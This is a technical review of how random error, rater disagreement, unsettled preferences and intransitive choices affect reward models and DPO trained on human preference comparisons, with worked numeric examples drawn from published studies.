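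Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how errors in preference choices affect training. They trained a large reward model on real human choices and treated its scores as the truth. They had a much smaller language model, with 770 million parameters, write pairs of responses, and trained it with DPO on choices between them, of which 5% to 50% were wrong. They measured how often the trained model's responses outscored those of the model it started from. When the error rate was below 30%, raising it by 10 percentage points lowered this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered the win rate by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly at a 45% error rate but did harm at 50%, when the choices contained no information.

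Gao and colleagues tested three kinds of error: random flips, choices that followed the Bradley–Terry model, and choices based on scores with random errors added. At the same error rate, all three did similar harm. Bradley–Terry errors did harm even though DPO assumes that kind of randomness, because using the right model only prevents a systematic mistake in the scores, and each choice still carries less information than an error-free one.

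The same pattern appears in robot control. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) simulated raters with various flaws on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. One rater gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, and another chose at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities. Compared with training on the true reward, both training methods tested often did poorly with either of these raters. They did fairly well with raters who called ties on similar clips or skipped pairs in which both clips were bad. On a four-legged walking task, ties and skips led to better policies than perfect choices did. A perfect rater names a winner however small the difference, which may push the reward model to exaggerate differences that hardly matter.

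### Preferences that are almost certain

Random error affects scores most when a preference is nearly unanimous. Moving a win rate from 50% to 51% changes the score gap by 0.04, while moving it from 99% to 99.99% changes the gap by 4.6. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) shows how such changes affect pairs that nobody has compared.

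Suppose A beats C 99% of the time and B beats C 98% of the time. The odds are 99 to 1 and 49 to 1, so A should beat B at odds of about 2 to 1, or 67%. If training pushes the first rate up to 99.99%, the prediction for A over B rises to 99.5%. (Xu and Kankanhalli give 96% for this example, but their formula gives 99.5%.) If the first rate slips to 98.01%, the prediction falls to 50%. An error of one percentage point on a pair with an obvious winner can therefore decide whether the model predicts a near-certain win or an even chance on another pair. They prove that any model based on score differences has this weakness, as long as the curve that converts those differences into win rates is smooth and symmetric and keeps rising towards 100%.

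Lapses make the problem worse, because the last percentage point may then depend on how careless the raters are. If they answer 2% of questions at random, true rates of 99% and 99.99% show up as 98% and 99%.

Xu and Kankanhalli looked for the effect in the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which they trained with DPO on made-up preferences about dogs, cats and birds. In one set, the dog beat the cat in 99% of the examples, the share in which the cat beat the bird varied from 0% to 100%, and no example compared the dog with the bird. The trained model's preferences swung from nearly 0% to nearly 100% after comparatively small changes in the data. However, some swings happened where the theory did not predict them, and the researchers suggest that the model's existing biases or difficulties in training may be responsible. The main experiment also kept the preference for the dog over the cat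 at 99%, so it doesn't show that milder preferences would have made training steadier.

A developer can soften near-certain preferences to make predictions elsewhere more stable, but the model then fits those preferences less well. Xu and Kankanhalli suggest that fitting them closely makes more sense for a model with a narrow purpose, such as suppressing unsafe responses, than for a general-purpose one. They also prove that models of rankings of three or more items are less sensitive than models of pairs, although rankings cost more to collect.

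### Remedies and what each one assumes

Repeating a comparison with new raters and taking the majority helps if their errors are independent and most people prefer the same response. When 84% of raters prefer one response, a majority of three picks it 93% of the time and a majority of five 97%. If nearly every rater misses the same flaw, the majority will probably miss it too. Majority votes also exaggerate the gaps between scores, because a majority of three turns a 75% preference into 84% and a 90% preference into 97%. A developer who wants accurate gaps should keep the individual votes. The money spent on three judgements of one pair could also buy one judgement on each of three different pairs.

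Label smoothing treats every recorded choice as slightly uncertain, for example as 90% for the winner and 10% for the loser. This keeps the scores finite when a response has won its only comparison. It doesn't correct for lapses, because it pulls predictions further towards 50%, the same direction lapses have already moved them. A true 90% preference that lapses have reduced to 82% becomes 76% after smoothing. Smoothing therefore suits cases where overconfidence is the main problem. Lee and colleagues found it ineffective against their simulated raters' wrong answers.

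A noise-corrected loss pushes in the opposite direction. If raters flip a known share ε of their answers, the developer can replace the usual loss with

corrected loss = ((1 − ε) × loss for the recorded choice − ε × loss for the opposite choice) / (1 − 2ε)

This equals the loss on error-free choices when averaged over the flips. With ε at 10%, the method corrects an observed 82% to a true 90%. The correction assumes that ε is known and the same for every pair. If the developer sets ε to 15% when it is really 10%, the 82% becomes 96%, and the odds become 22 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. The method also becomes less stable as noise grows. At 45%, the recorded choice gets a weight of 5.5 and the opposite choice a weight of −4.5, so small chance variations in the data have large effects. Christiano and colleagues' random-answer term makes the same assumption, but it changes the predicted probability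 instead of subtracting one loss from another.

Filtering removes comparisons that are likely to be wrong. Gao and colleagues kept only pairs whose score gap implied at least a threshold level of confidence in the winner. A threshold of 80% removed more than half of the pairs, yet it consistently improved the results when errors were more common on close pairs. It didn't help with random flips, because the filter removed near-ties and random flips are just as common on clear pairs. A threshold of 99% removed so much data that the results got worse. These gains are probably optimistic, because Gao and colleagues filtered with the same scores they used to define the correct winners and evaluate the final models. A developer would have to filter with an imperfect reward model.

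Gao and colleagues also tried strengthening DPO's penalty for drifting from the starting model, but this generally didn't help and sometimes did harm. One possible reason is that noise already weakens the training signal, and a heavier penalty weakens it further. To produce 40% Bradley–Terry errors on the summarising task, they divided the score gaps by 3.9, which has the same effect on the ideal policy as making the penalty 3.9 times stronger.

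Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, kept the plain Bradley–Terry loss and worked on the data. They collected 40 million pairs, mostly from public datasets, and trained on 26 million. In the first stage, people verified choices using search engines and other tools, and LLM judges labelled more pairs after seeing similar ones with human verdicts. Over eight rounds, the researchers used the current reward model's mistakes to choose which pairs to label next, producing about a million pairs. The second stage, which involved no people, kept the pairs on which the reward model confidently matched the existing label and used automatic checks to deal with the others.

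The resulting 8-billion-parameter model, built on Qwen3, averaged 79.3% on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open model in the comparison, which had 70 billion parameters. The 0.6-billion-parameter version averaged 70.9%, close to the 71.2% of the team's previous 27-billion-parameter model. Some of this improvement may come from newer base models, although Liu and colleagues report further tests in which both the amount of data and the curation contributed. They also compared several reward models built on Gemma-2-27B and found that none with a modified loss beat the original on average, though they limit this result to that family of models.

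Consistency checks like those in the second stage assume that a label is usually wrong when it conflicts with a good reward model. But the reward model might be unreliable for that kind of comparison, or the label might record a real preference that most raters don't share. If the labels and the reward model have the same bias, the biased pairs pass the checks.

### When noise varies from item to item

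A single noise rate cannot describe a dataset in which raters judge recipes reliably but guess about proofs. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, therefore try to identify suspicious labels one by one. Their reward model scores single responses instead of learning from pairs. During training, the method matches labelled responses to the model's predictions, and it penalises a match more if the texts differ in meaning or the label differs from the predicted score. It matches only a set share of the data and leaves out the items with the highest penalties, so in effect it drops labels that conflict with the scores of similar texts.

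Pan and colleagues report better results than existing methods on several benchmarks. Their method assumes that similar texts deserve similar scores. This is often true, but not for the two proofs, which are almost identical except in line 31. The method also requires a developer to decide in advance how much of the data to match.

A model can also give each response a range of possible scores. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a model to output a probability for each score from 1 to 9. A response wins if a score drawn at random from its distribution is higher than one drawn from the other response's. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which every response's scores follow a Gumbel distribution with the same spread.

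Suppose A always scores 6 and C always scores 4. If B always scores 5, it loses to A and beats C every time. If B is hard to judge and scores 3, 5 or 7 with equal probability, its average is still 5, but it loses to A only two-thirds of the time and beats C only two-thirds of the time. A single score for B can't produce both patterns unless the scores of A and C change. On the same 32-billion-parameter base model, replacing a loss that treats scores as random draws with the Bradley–Terry loss lowered benchmark results by 1.1 to 2.1 percentage points. The random-draw method assumes the two responses' scores are drawn independently, so it can't represent a pair that is hard to judge only because the responses resemble each other.

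### Estimating noise without true labels

Several of these remedies need a noise rate, but developers rarely have true labels to measure it with. The most common substitute is to compare one set of labels with another. Gao and colleagues collect published noise rates calculated this way, including 19% to 37% for people judging chatbot answers on a benchmark called MT-Bench. If the reference labels also contain errors, the estimate is too high. Two raters who each make independent errors on 16% of pairs disagree on 27% of them, so treating one rater's labels as the truth overstates the other's error rate by more than half.

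Pan and colleagues used a program called Cleanlab, which compares labels with a trained classifier's predictions and flags labels that may be wrong. It flagged 1.4% of labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 39% in HH-RLHF and 47.8% in SHP. A flag means that the label and the classifier disagree, and either could be wrong. A low figure doesn't prove that the labels are accurate, because if raters always preferred the longer response, a classifier could learn that pattern and Cleanlab would flag almost nothing.

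The two highest figures may come partly from how the researchers prepared the data. Pan and colleagues list 321,600 items for HH-RLHF, twice its roughly 160,800 training pairs, so they seem to have split each pair into one response labelled good and one labelled bad. A good response that lost to an excellent one would be labelled bad. If responses meet random opponents and the better one always wins, a classifier given one response at a time will still get about 25% of the labels wrong, even if it measures each response's quality exactly. A dataset with no rater errors could therefore look quite noisy.

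Gao and colleagues list lower noise rates for the same two datasets, about 28% to 30% for HH-RLHF and 26% for SHP. But in these figures, every mismatch between a human choice and an LLM judge or reward model counts as the model's error, whereas Pan and colleagues treat the human labels as suspect and can count the same mismatch as human error.

A more direct way to estimate lapses is to mix in pairs with a clear winner, such as an answer and a copy with its sentences scrambled. If raters pick the scrambled copy 4% of the time, they are probably answering about 8% of these questions at random. With 200 such pairs, the true figure could be anywhere from about 2% to 14%. The estimate assumes that raters don't recognise the test pairs and are equally careless on the rest.

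A developer can measure random error of every kind by showing raters the same pairs twice, far enough apart that they have forgotten their first answers. If raters repeat their choice 80% of the time, this could mean that they make errors on about 11% of all pairs, or that they are certain about 60% of the pairs and guess on the other 40%.

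## Disagreement and unsettled preferences that look like error

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot what to do about a landlord who won't return a deposit. Response A suggests a letter that threatens legal action, and response B suggests a friendly phone call. Of 100 raters, 60 pick A and 40 pick B. Fitting one score to each response treats this split as chance variation around a slight preference for A, but the raters may have split for other reasons.

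When 100 people split 60 to 40 over which of two responses is "more helpful", they may have different values. Perhaps the 60 think people should insist on their rights, and the other 40 care more about staying on good terms. Or they may all want the same things but read the question differently, because the "more helpful" response could be the one that is more informative, more reassuring or easier to act on. Or many of them may have no settled preference and pick whichever response has a detail they happen to notice.

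The developer should respond differently in each case. If the raters have different values, the chatbot could mention both options or give different advice to different users. If the raters read the question differently, the developer should rewrite it. If the raters have no settled preference, asking more people won't help. More raters can reveal a preference hidden by random error, but here they would only reveal what sways undecided people, such as which response came first.

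*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies decades of survey research to this problem. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost unrelated answers to the same political question months apart. Researchers call an answer with no opinion behind it a non-attitude. A person forms a constructed preference on the spot from whatever comes to mind, so it shifts with the context. For example, people choose differently when they read "90% survival rate" instead of "10% mortality rate". A constructed preference still carries some information. Someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on it can be defensible.

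### Telling the causes apart

Asking the same rater about the same pair again shows whether a preference is settled. A rater with firm values should make the same choice a month later, and so should one who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", but a rater with no settled preference will often switch. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning, or swapping the order of the responses, shows whether an unsettled choice depends on wording or order.

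Neither test can tell whether raters hold different values or read the question differently, because both kinds of disagreement are stable. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing raters about how they understood the question, or comparing groups. One statistical method finds people in different groups who answer most related questions alike, then looks for questions they still answer differently. A developer could also define "helpful" as leaving the tenant better off overall and ask again. This should shrink a split caused by different readings, but raters who disagree about whether money or goodwill matters more will stay divided.

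All these tests need more than one anonymous choice per rater. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that such choices reveal only the overall split, however many a developer collects. Here are three groups of raters who all divide 50–50:

| Raters | One forced choice each | Same choice when asked twice | Abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each has a preference that changes from day to day | 50–50 | 50% | 0% |
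| Half always prefer A and half always prefer B | 50–50 | 100% | 0% |
| Nobody prefers either response | 50–50 | 50% | 100% |

Asking twice picks out the second group, and letting raters abstain picks out the third.

Repeating questions can also separate disagreement caused by raters' own inconsistency from disagreement caused by lasting differences between them. On a pair that splits raters 60 to 40, two different raters will disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). If raters who judge the pair twice contradict themselves 18% of the time, the other 30 percentage points come from lasting differences. Saravanan and colleagues prove that this subtraction is exact if a rater's second answer doesn't depend on the first, which again requires leaving raters enough time to forget their first answer.

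The tests of this method used only simulated data, with 512 single choices for each pair. A rule based on these choices alone was little better than chance at choosing between averaging out noise, personalising the answers and asking again. It became reliable when it also used repeated judgements and judgements with an option to abstain, up to 64 of each per pair. Few developers would collect that many judgements of one pair, so most would have to pool similar pairs.

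### Evidence from real raters

Lasting disagreement is easy to find in preference data. For *Diverging Preferences* (2024), researchers sorted 100 randomly chosen disagreements from each of two datasets by cause. Three of them then classified 50 more from each dataset to check that the categories worked. Raters differed over length, layout and taste, over whether the model should refuse a request, and over which refusal was better when both responses were refusals. Raters tend to favour longer responses on average, but they often disagreed about how long a response should be. A reward model that learns only the average will therefore favour long answers even for people who want short ones.

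Unsettled judgements are harder to find, because few datasets include repeat ratings of the same thing by the same person. Ghafouri and colleagues used two datasets with ratings from 0 to 100. In PRISM, a collection of conversations with chatbots, they found 44 cases in which someone rated an identical exchange more than once and changed the rating by at least 15 points. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. In one of the 14, a rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. These proportions apply only to ratings already found to be inconsistent, and they depend on the researchers' view of which exchanges give people a reason to prefer anything.

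In the other dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. On three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded version, but may not have understood the second request.

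The more consistent half of the raters also rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half did. Filtering out highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, though removing raters at random would also flip some close majorities. If inconsistent raters tend to be more lenient, averaging over more raters of the same kind won't cancel out the leniency. But the link may be partly mechanical, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

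Someone might rate A and B at 87 and 77 one day and 54 and 44 another, yet pick A both times. Pairwise comparison removes this kind of drift, so the 18.6% doesn't estimate how many pairwise choices would change. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that comparing two concrete outputs is sometimes more direct than answering an abstract question. They leave open whether filtering raters would improve a reward model. Still, their result gives developers a reason to check whether raters who contradict themselves on pairs also lean one way, for instance towards the more permissive response.

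*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared the verdicts of different groups of raters. In the MultiPref dataset, two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs of responses. The main analysis kept the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too. The groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs. They named opposite winners on 9.2% of the pairs, and in the other disagreements one group called a tie. On 246 items from the benchmark MT-Bench, the benchmark's authors and outside experts named opposite winners 8.5% of the time.

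These reversals alone don't show that experts and crowdworkers want different things. Even if all four raters came from a single population that split 84 to 16 on every pair, the two experts and the two crowdworkers would still choose opposite winners on about 7% of the pairs where each group agreed internally. Two raters per group are too few to distinguish a difference between groups from ordinary variation between individuals, and the two experts disagreed with each other on half of all pairs. Jha also found that three LLM judges agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. This could reflect a real difference between the groups or just noisier verdicts from the experts.

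The differences mostly averaged out in a ranking of whole models, and both groups put MultiPref's six models in the same order. Switching groups typically moved a model's win rate by about 2 percentage points, enough to reorder models that are close together. Jha estimates that switching groups would change the order of a six-model leaderboard 28% of the time and a ten-model leaderboard 86% of the time.

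Comparisons can also produce a loser when raters find both responses acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysian participants judged AI responses to 107 prompts about local life, such as which language to use at work. Each prompt had three responses, and three participants marked each response as acceptable or not. On 79% of prompts, at least two responses were each acceptable to a majority of raters. Picking a single winner would discard the others, even though participants often gave sensible written reasons for accepting them. Chua and colleagues illustrate this with the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

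The 79% shows that people found most of the responses acceptable, but it isn't evidence of distinct cultural viewpoints. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more with majority support. The written reasons are better evidence of distinct viewpoints, though the paper presents only a few examples. Participants also had no way to record a clear preference between two responses they accepted.

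### What one score does to a divided population

In the tenant's question, suppose the 60 people who prefer A would each gain 1 unit of benefit from getting A instead of B, and the other 40 would each lose 10. Choosing A would leave the group 340 units worse off overall. If everyone votes for the response that benefits them more, A still wins 60% of comparisons, and its Bradley–Terry score is 0.41 higher than B's. The recorded choices would be the same if the 40 each lost a tenth of a unit or a thousand units.

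Random error can restore some of this information. If each person follows the Bradley–Terry model, with benefit as the score, the 60 pick A only 73% of the time because they don't care much, while the 40 almost always pick B. A then wins just 44% of comparisons. But once someone picks B every time, stronger feelings make no difference. In an example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), 90% of people prefer one response by half a unit, and the other 10% find it offensive and lose 10.5 units. The majority picks it 62% of the time, so it wins 56% of all comparisons even though it lowers the average benefit.

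In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that no method can always determine from comparisons alone which response has the higher average benefit, even with unlimited data. They imagine a chatbot that advises students applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their choices teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which saves most users a little time but deprives poorer students of information they badly need.

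They also show what fitting one score per response recovers instead, which is the order of the responses' Borda counts. A response's Borda count is its average win rate against all the other responses. Suppose 60 raters rank three responses A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A:

| Response | Win rate against A | Against B | Against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
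| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers A to each of the others, but B has the highest Borda count because nobody ranks it last. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores also put B first, about 0.3 above A. They predict that B beats A 58% of the time, but it actually does so 40% of the time. B comes first because each response's predicted wins at the best fit equal its actual wins, as described earlier. A response with a higher score has more predicted wins, so the scores must rank the responses by their actual wins.

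The order of A and B also depends on what else is in the dataset. Suppose we replace C with a response D, which the 60 rank between A and B and the 40 rank last. A's Borda count rises to 80% and B's falls to 40%, so A now comes first, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B. DPO has the same weakness. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* gives an example where adding a third response that is nobody's favourite reverses the order of the first two.

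Siththaranjan and colleagues also describe the Borda count as replacing the benefit each person gets from a response with that response's percentile in the person's own ranking, then averaging the percentiles. A response that someone prefers to 90% of the others counts as 0.9, whether they love it or mildly like it. Ignoring the strength of preferences works against the low-income students, but it also prevents a few people with extreme views from dominating. If people's deviations from the average benefit are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, the Borda count generally ranks responses in the same order as the average benefit.

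The theorem assumes that every pair is equally likely to be compared and that the model can give each response any score. Training a neural network on one comparison per prompt satisfies neither condition, so a real reward model may not follow the Borda order exactly.

### Remedies and their limits

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which predicts a distribution of scores for each response, much like the random-draw method described earlier. The distribution is either a bell curve or a set of probabilities, one for each of several score levels. A wide distribution indicates that people judge the response differently.

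They tested this on HH-RLHF, in which raters judged half the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The model had no information about which standard the raters had used. When it represented each response's score as a bell curve, differences between responses accounted for 89% of the variation in scores after training on only the helpfulness half, 77% for the harmlessness half and 53% for both together. The lower figure for the combined data showed that it mixed two standards.

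The researchers then used jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on both halves scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. A distributional model that judged each response by a score near the bottom of its range did so for 13.4%, with slightly lower accuracy on helpfulness (66.2% compared with 68.2%). The improvement came from using these pessimistic scores, because the same model preferred the harmful answer for 32.1% of prompts when it used average scores. Pessimism makes sense for safety, but it could also teach a chatbot to avoid every joke that a few people dislike. Random error also widens the range of scores, so a wide range alone isn't enough to identify its cause.

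Pairwise choices also don't fully determine how wide these ranges are. Suppose A's average score is 2 and B's is 1, each with a standard deviation of 1. The predicted chance that A wins is 76%. If we multiply all four numbers by ten, the prediction is still 76%, so we can't tell the two versions apart however many comparisons we collect. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) solve this by also labeling individual responses as good, normal or bad. They prove that the two thresholds between these categories are enough to determine both the average and the spread.

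Without the rough labels, a model that predicted averages and spreads did about as well as Bradley–Terry. With labels based on DeepSeek-V4-Flash's judgements, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref scored 80.4% on RewardBench, compared with 71.7% for Bradley–Terry. On another benchmark, PPE-P, it scored slightly lower, at 58.2% compared with 59.3%. Some of the RewardBench gain may come from the stronger DeepSeek model's judgements of quality rather than from modelling disagreement better. The rough labels also require rating single responses, which pairwise comparison was meant to avoid.

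A developer who knows which raters belong to which group can train a separate reward model for each. On the tenant's question, one model would score the letter higher and the other the phone call. Each model has less data, and the developer must decide which one applies to a new user. The groups also have to match the real divisions, so splitting raters by age won't help if people of every age disagree about landlords. Ghafouri and colleagues add that personalising makes sense only for people with stable preferences. A model fitted to someone's non-attitudes would be learning noise. In their data, demographic and psychological traits explained little of who was inconsistent, so developers can't easily screen out such raters in advance.

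If the groups are unknown, a developer can try to infer them from rankings of three or more responses, because a ranking shows which preferences go together. Raheja and Pochhi call such rankings necessary. Someone who puts the letter first, a lawyer's phone number second and the friendly call last probably favours firmness in general. Several comparisons by the same rater can give similar clues, but only if the dataset records who made them. Jha notes that HelpSteer2, for example, was published with combined scores and no rater identities. Rankings still don't show how much anyone cares, or whether two kinds of rater differ in their values or in how they read the question.

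### When pooling works

Many comparisons don't need any of these remedies. If one response answers the tenant's question and the other explains how to become a landlord, nearly everyone will pick the first, whatever their values and however they understand "helpful". Ignoring how strongly people feel does little harm here, because nobody loses much from the majority's choice. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that stable preferences probably lie behind many RLHF judgements of this kind, and that pooling these judgements recovers a real signal.

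How reassuring this is depends on how many training pairs have such a clear winner. Jha checked whether experts and crowdworkers differed less when the two models were further apart in quality. Across all pairs, including those that needed a tie-breaking rule, the two groups' verdicts differed on 48% of pairs from the most closely matched models and 51% of pairs from the least closely matched. The gap between two models is only a rough guide to the gap between two particular responses, since a strong model sometimes gives the worse answer. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that disagreement occurs only in near-ties. Clear winners are also likely to become rarer as models improve, if developers keep comparing responses from the same model.

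Raters may also agree almost unanimously because the people who would disagree are missing. If every rater in the college example came from a high-income family, they might all prefer the answer that leaves out the Pell Grant. That answer would then look clearly better, and asking the same raters again would only strengthen that impression.

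## Intransitive preferences, and how to tell them from noise

A group's majority preferences can form a cycle even when each rater is consistent. Suppose the chatbot has a third reply to the tenant, response C, which recommends a free legal advice service. One rater ranks the replies A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No three scores can fit this cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described the paradox in 1785.

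When every pair has a winner, checking sets of three is enough to find out whether there are any cycles. Any longer cycle includes three items that form a cycle themselves, as *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (2026) notes. For example, A might beat B, B beat C, C beat D and D beat A. Then A, B and C form a cycle if C beats A, and A, C and D form one if A beats C.

### Transitivity for choices and for win rates

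A rater's choices are transitive if, whenever they pick A over B and B over C, they also pick A over C. One careless click can break this rule, so researchers restate it for win rates. Weak stochastic transitivity means that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A also beats C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity, which every model based on score differences implies, also requires A's win rate over C to be at least as high as the higher of the other two rates.

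In *Transitivity of Preferences*, the psychologists Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) instead ask whether the choices could all have come from consistent rankings, possibly a different one each time. Any ranking of A, B and C agrees with either one or two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A", so if every choice comes from some ranking, the three win rates must add up to between 100% and 200%.

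| A beats B | B beats C | C beats A | Weak transitivity | Strong transitivity | Possible from consistent rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 10% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 75% | 75% | 40% | Yes | No | Yes |
| 67% | 67% | 67% | No | No | Yes |
| 90% | 90% | 30% | Yes | No | No |

Condorcet's raters produce the 67% pattern. The 90%, 90%, 30% pattern looks more orderly because A usually beats C, but its percentages add up to 210%. Consistent rankings can't produce a total above 200%, so at least some of the choices behind this pattern can't have come from a consistent ranking.

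### One rater, several criteria

A single person can also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, described a sensible-looking rule that has this effect. Here is a version for AI responses:

| Response | Factual errors | Clarity out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 3 |

The rater cares most about accuracy but doesn't trust her fact-checking enough to act on a difference of one error. When the gap is that small, she picks the clearer response. She therefore picks A over B and B over C for clarity, then C over A for accuracy. Tversky's example was an employer who wants the most intelligent applicant but ignores small gaps in IQ because the test isn't perfectly reliable.

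A person's choices can also form a cycle even if that person never has cyclic preferences. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine a professor who meets a student three days a week, teaches in a different building each day, and always picks the closer of two meeting places. From closest to farthest, the places are A, B, C on Monday; B, C, A on Wednesday; and C, A, B on Friday. Over the term she picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. This is the same pattern as with Condorcet's three raters, except that one person holds the three rankings on different days. A rater whose idea of a good answer shifts from session to session could produce it too.

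### Cycles by chance

If three responses are equally good and a rater flips a coin for each pair, there are eight equally likely results. Two of them are cycles, one in each direction, so chance alone produces a cycle 25% of the time.

Cycles are rarer when the responses differ in quality. In the earlier example, A beats B 75% of the time, B beats C 75% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. The probability that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.10, or 5.6%. The probability of the opposite cycle is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.90, also 5.6%. Together these give the 11% mentioned earlier, even though the underlying preferences contain no cycle.

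Taking the majority of three independent raters on each pair reduces the rate of cycles to about 4%. If the responses are exactly equal, more raters don't help, because even a majority of 101 raters is a coin flip and cycles still occur 25% of the time.

Kendall and Smith proposed counting cycles of three as a measure of inconsistency. The count depends only on how many comparisons each response won. In a set of three without a cycle, exactly one response beats both others, and a response with w wins beats both others in w(w − 1)/2 sets. Five responses make ten sets of three. If they won 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 comparisons, then 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 sets have no cycle and the other three are cycles. Deciding every comparison by coin flip would give 2.5 cycles on average.

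Having many cycles doesn't always mean that someone's preferences are seriously inconsistent. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine someone who prefers higher-numbered items in a set numbered 0 to 101, with one exception. Preferring item 0 to item 2 would create one cycle, while preferring item 0 to item 101 would create 100. In both cases, reversing that one choice would make the preferences consistent.

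It helps to record who judged which pair, because different causes of cycles leave different patterns:

| Raters | Cycles when one rater judges all three pairs in one sitting | Cycles when a different rater judges each pair |
|---|---|---|
| All follow the accuracy-and-clarity rule | 100%, all in one direction | 100%, all in one direction |
| Split evenly among Condorcet's three rankings | 0% | 33%, mostly in one direction |
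| All flip coins | 25%, equally in both directions | 25%, equally in both directions |

### What the direction of a cycle reveals

The two directions were equally likely in the 75%, 75%, 90% example because those rates follow the Bradley–Terry model. If the responses have strengths a, b and c, the probability that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A is

a/(a + b) × b/(b + c) × c/(c + a)

The probability of the opposite cycle is b/(a + b) × c/(b + c) × a/(c + a). Both products have the numerator abc and the same denominator, so the two probabilities are equal whatever the strengths are.

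The direction of cycles can help distinguish intransitive group preferences from coin flips. In Condorcet's group, two-thirds of raters prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. If a different rater judges each pair, the cycle A, B, C appears 30% of the time (8/27) and its reverse only 4% of the time (1/27). The total of 33% is not far above the 25% expected from coin flips, but coin flips would produce both directions equally often. In 27 sets of three judgements, we should see about nine cycles, eight of them in the same direction. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur only 4% of the time.

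However, an uneven split doesn't prove that the preferences are cyclic. Suppose a rater's true ranking is A, B, C and he makes an error on 10% of pairs, no matter how obvious the answer is. The cycle in which C beats A takes one error and occurs 8.1% of the time. The reverse cycle takes two errors and occurs 0.9% of the time. The ratio is 9 to 1, even more uneven than for Condorcet's group, yet he picks A over C 90% of the time. The test has detected only that his flat error rate violates the Bradley–Terry model.

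The ratio between the two directions of the cycle equals the odds of A over B, times the odds of B over C, times the odds of C over A. In a true cycle all three odds are above 1, so the ratio is too. A ratio of 1 therefore rules out a true cycle, but two strong preferences in an ordinary ranking can also make the ratio uneven. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) draws the same distinction, noting that preferences can have a cyclic component and still be transitive.

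The remaining step is to check each win rate directly. A 67% win rate is two standard errors above an even split after about 36 comparisons, and all three pairs have to pass this test. A cycle of 51% majorities would need about 10,000 comparisons per pair. It would also matter much less, since choosing any of the three responses would disappoint barely more than half the raters.

### The dispute over Tversky's gambles

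Psychologists have argued for decades about whether individuals really have cyclic preferences. Tversky designed an experiment to produce them, using five gambles that ranged from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00. The payoffs were printed as numbers, but the chances appeared only as shaded parts of a disc, so small differences in probability were hard to see. He expected people to choose between neighbouring gambles by payoff and between distant ones by the chance of winning.

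Tversky screened 18 Harvard students and kept the eight whose early choices showed this pattern. Each judged every pair of gambles 20 times over five weeks. One student picked each gamble over the next, less lucrative one 75% to 85% of the time, but picked the last gamble over the first 85% of the time. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, five of them significantly by Tversky's test, and all the violations ran in the direction he predicted. Because he selected the students for this pattern, the experiment could show that such cycles exist but not how common they are.

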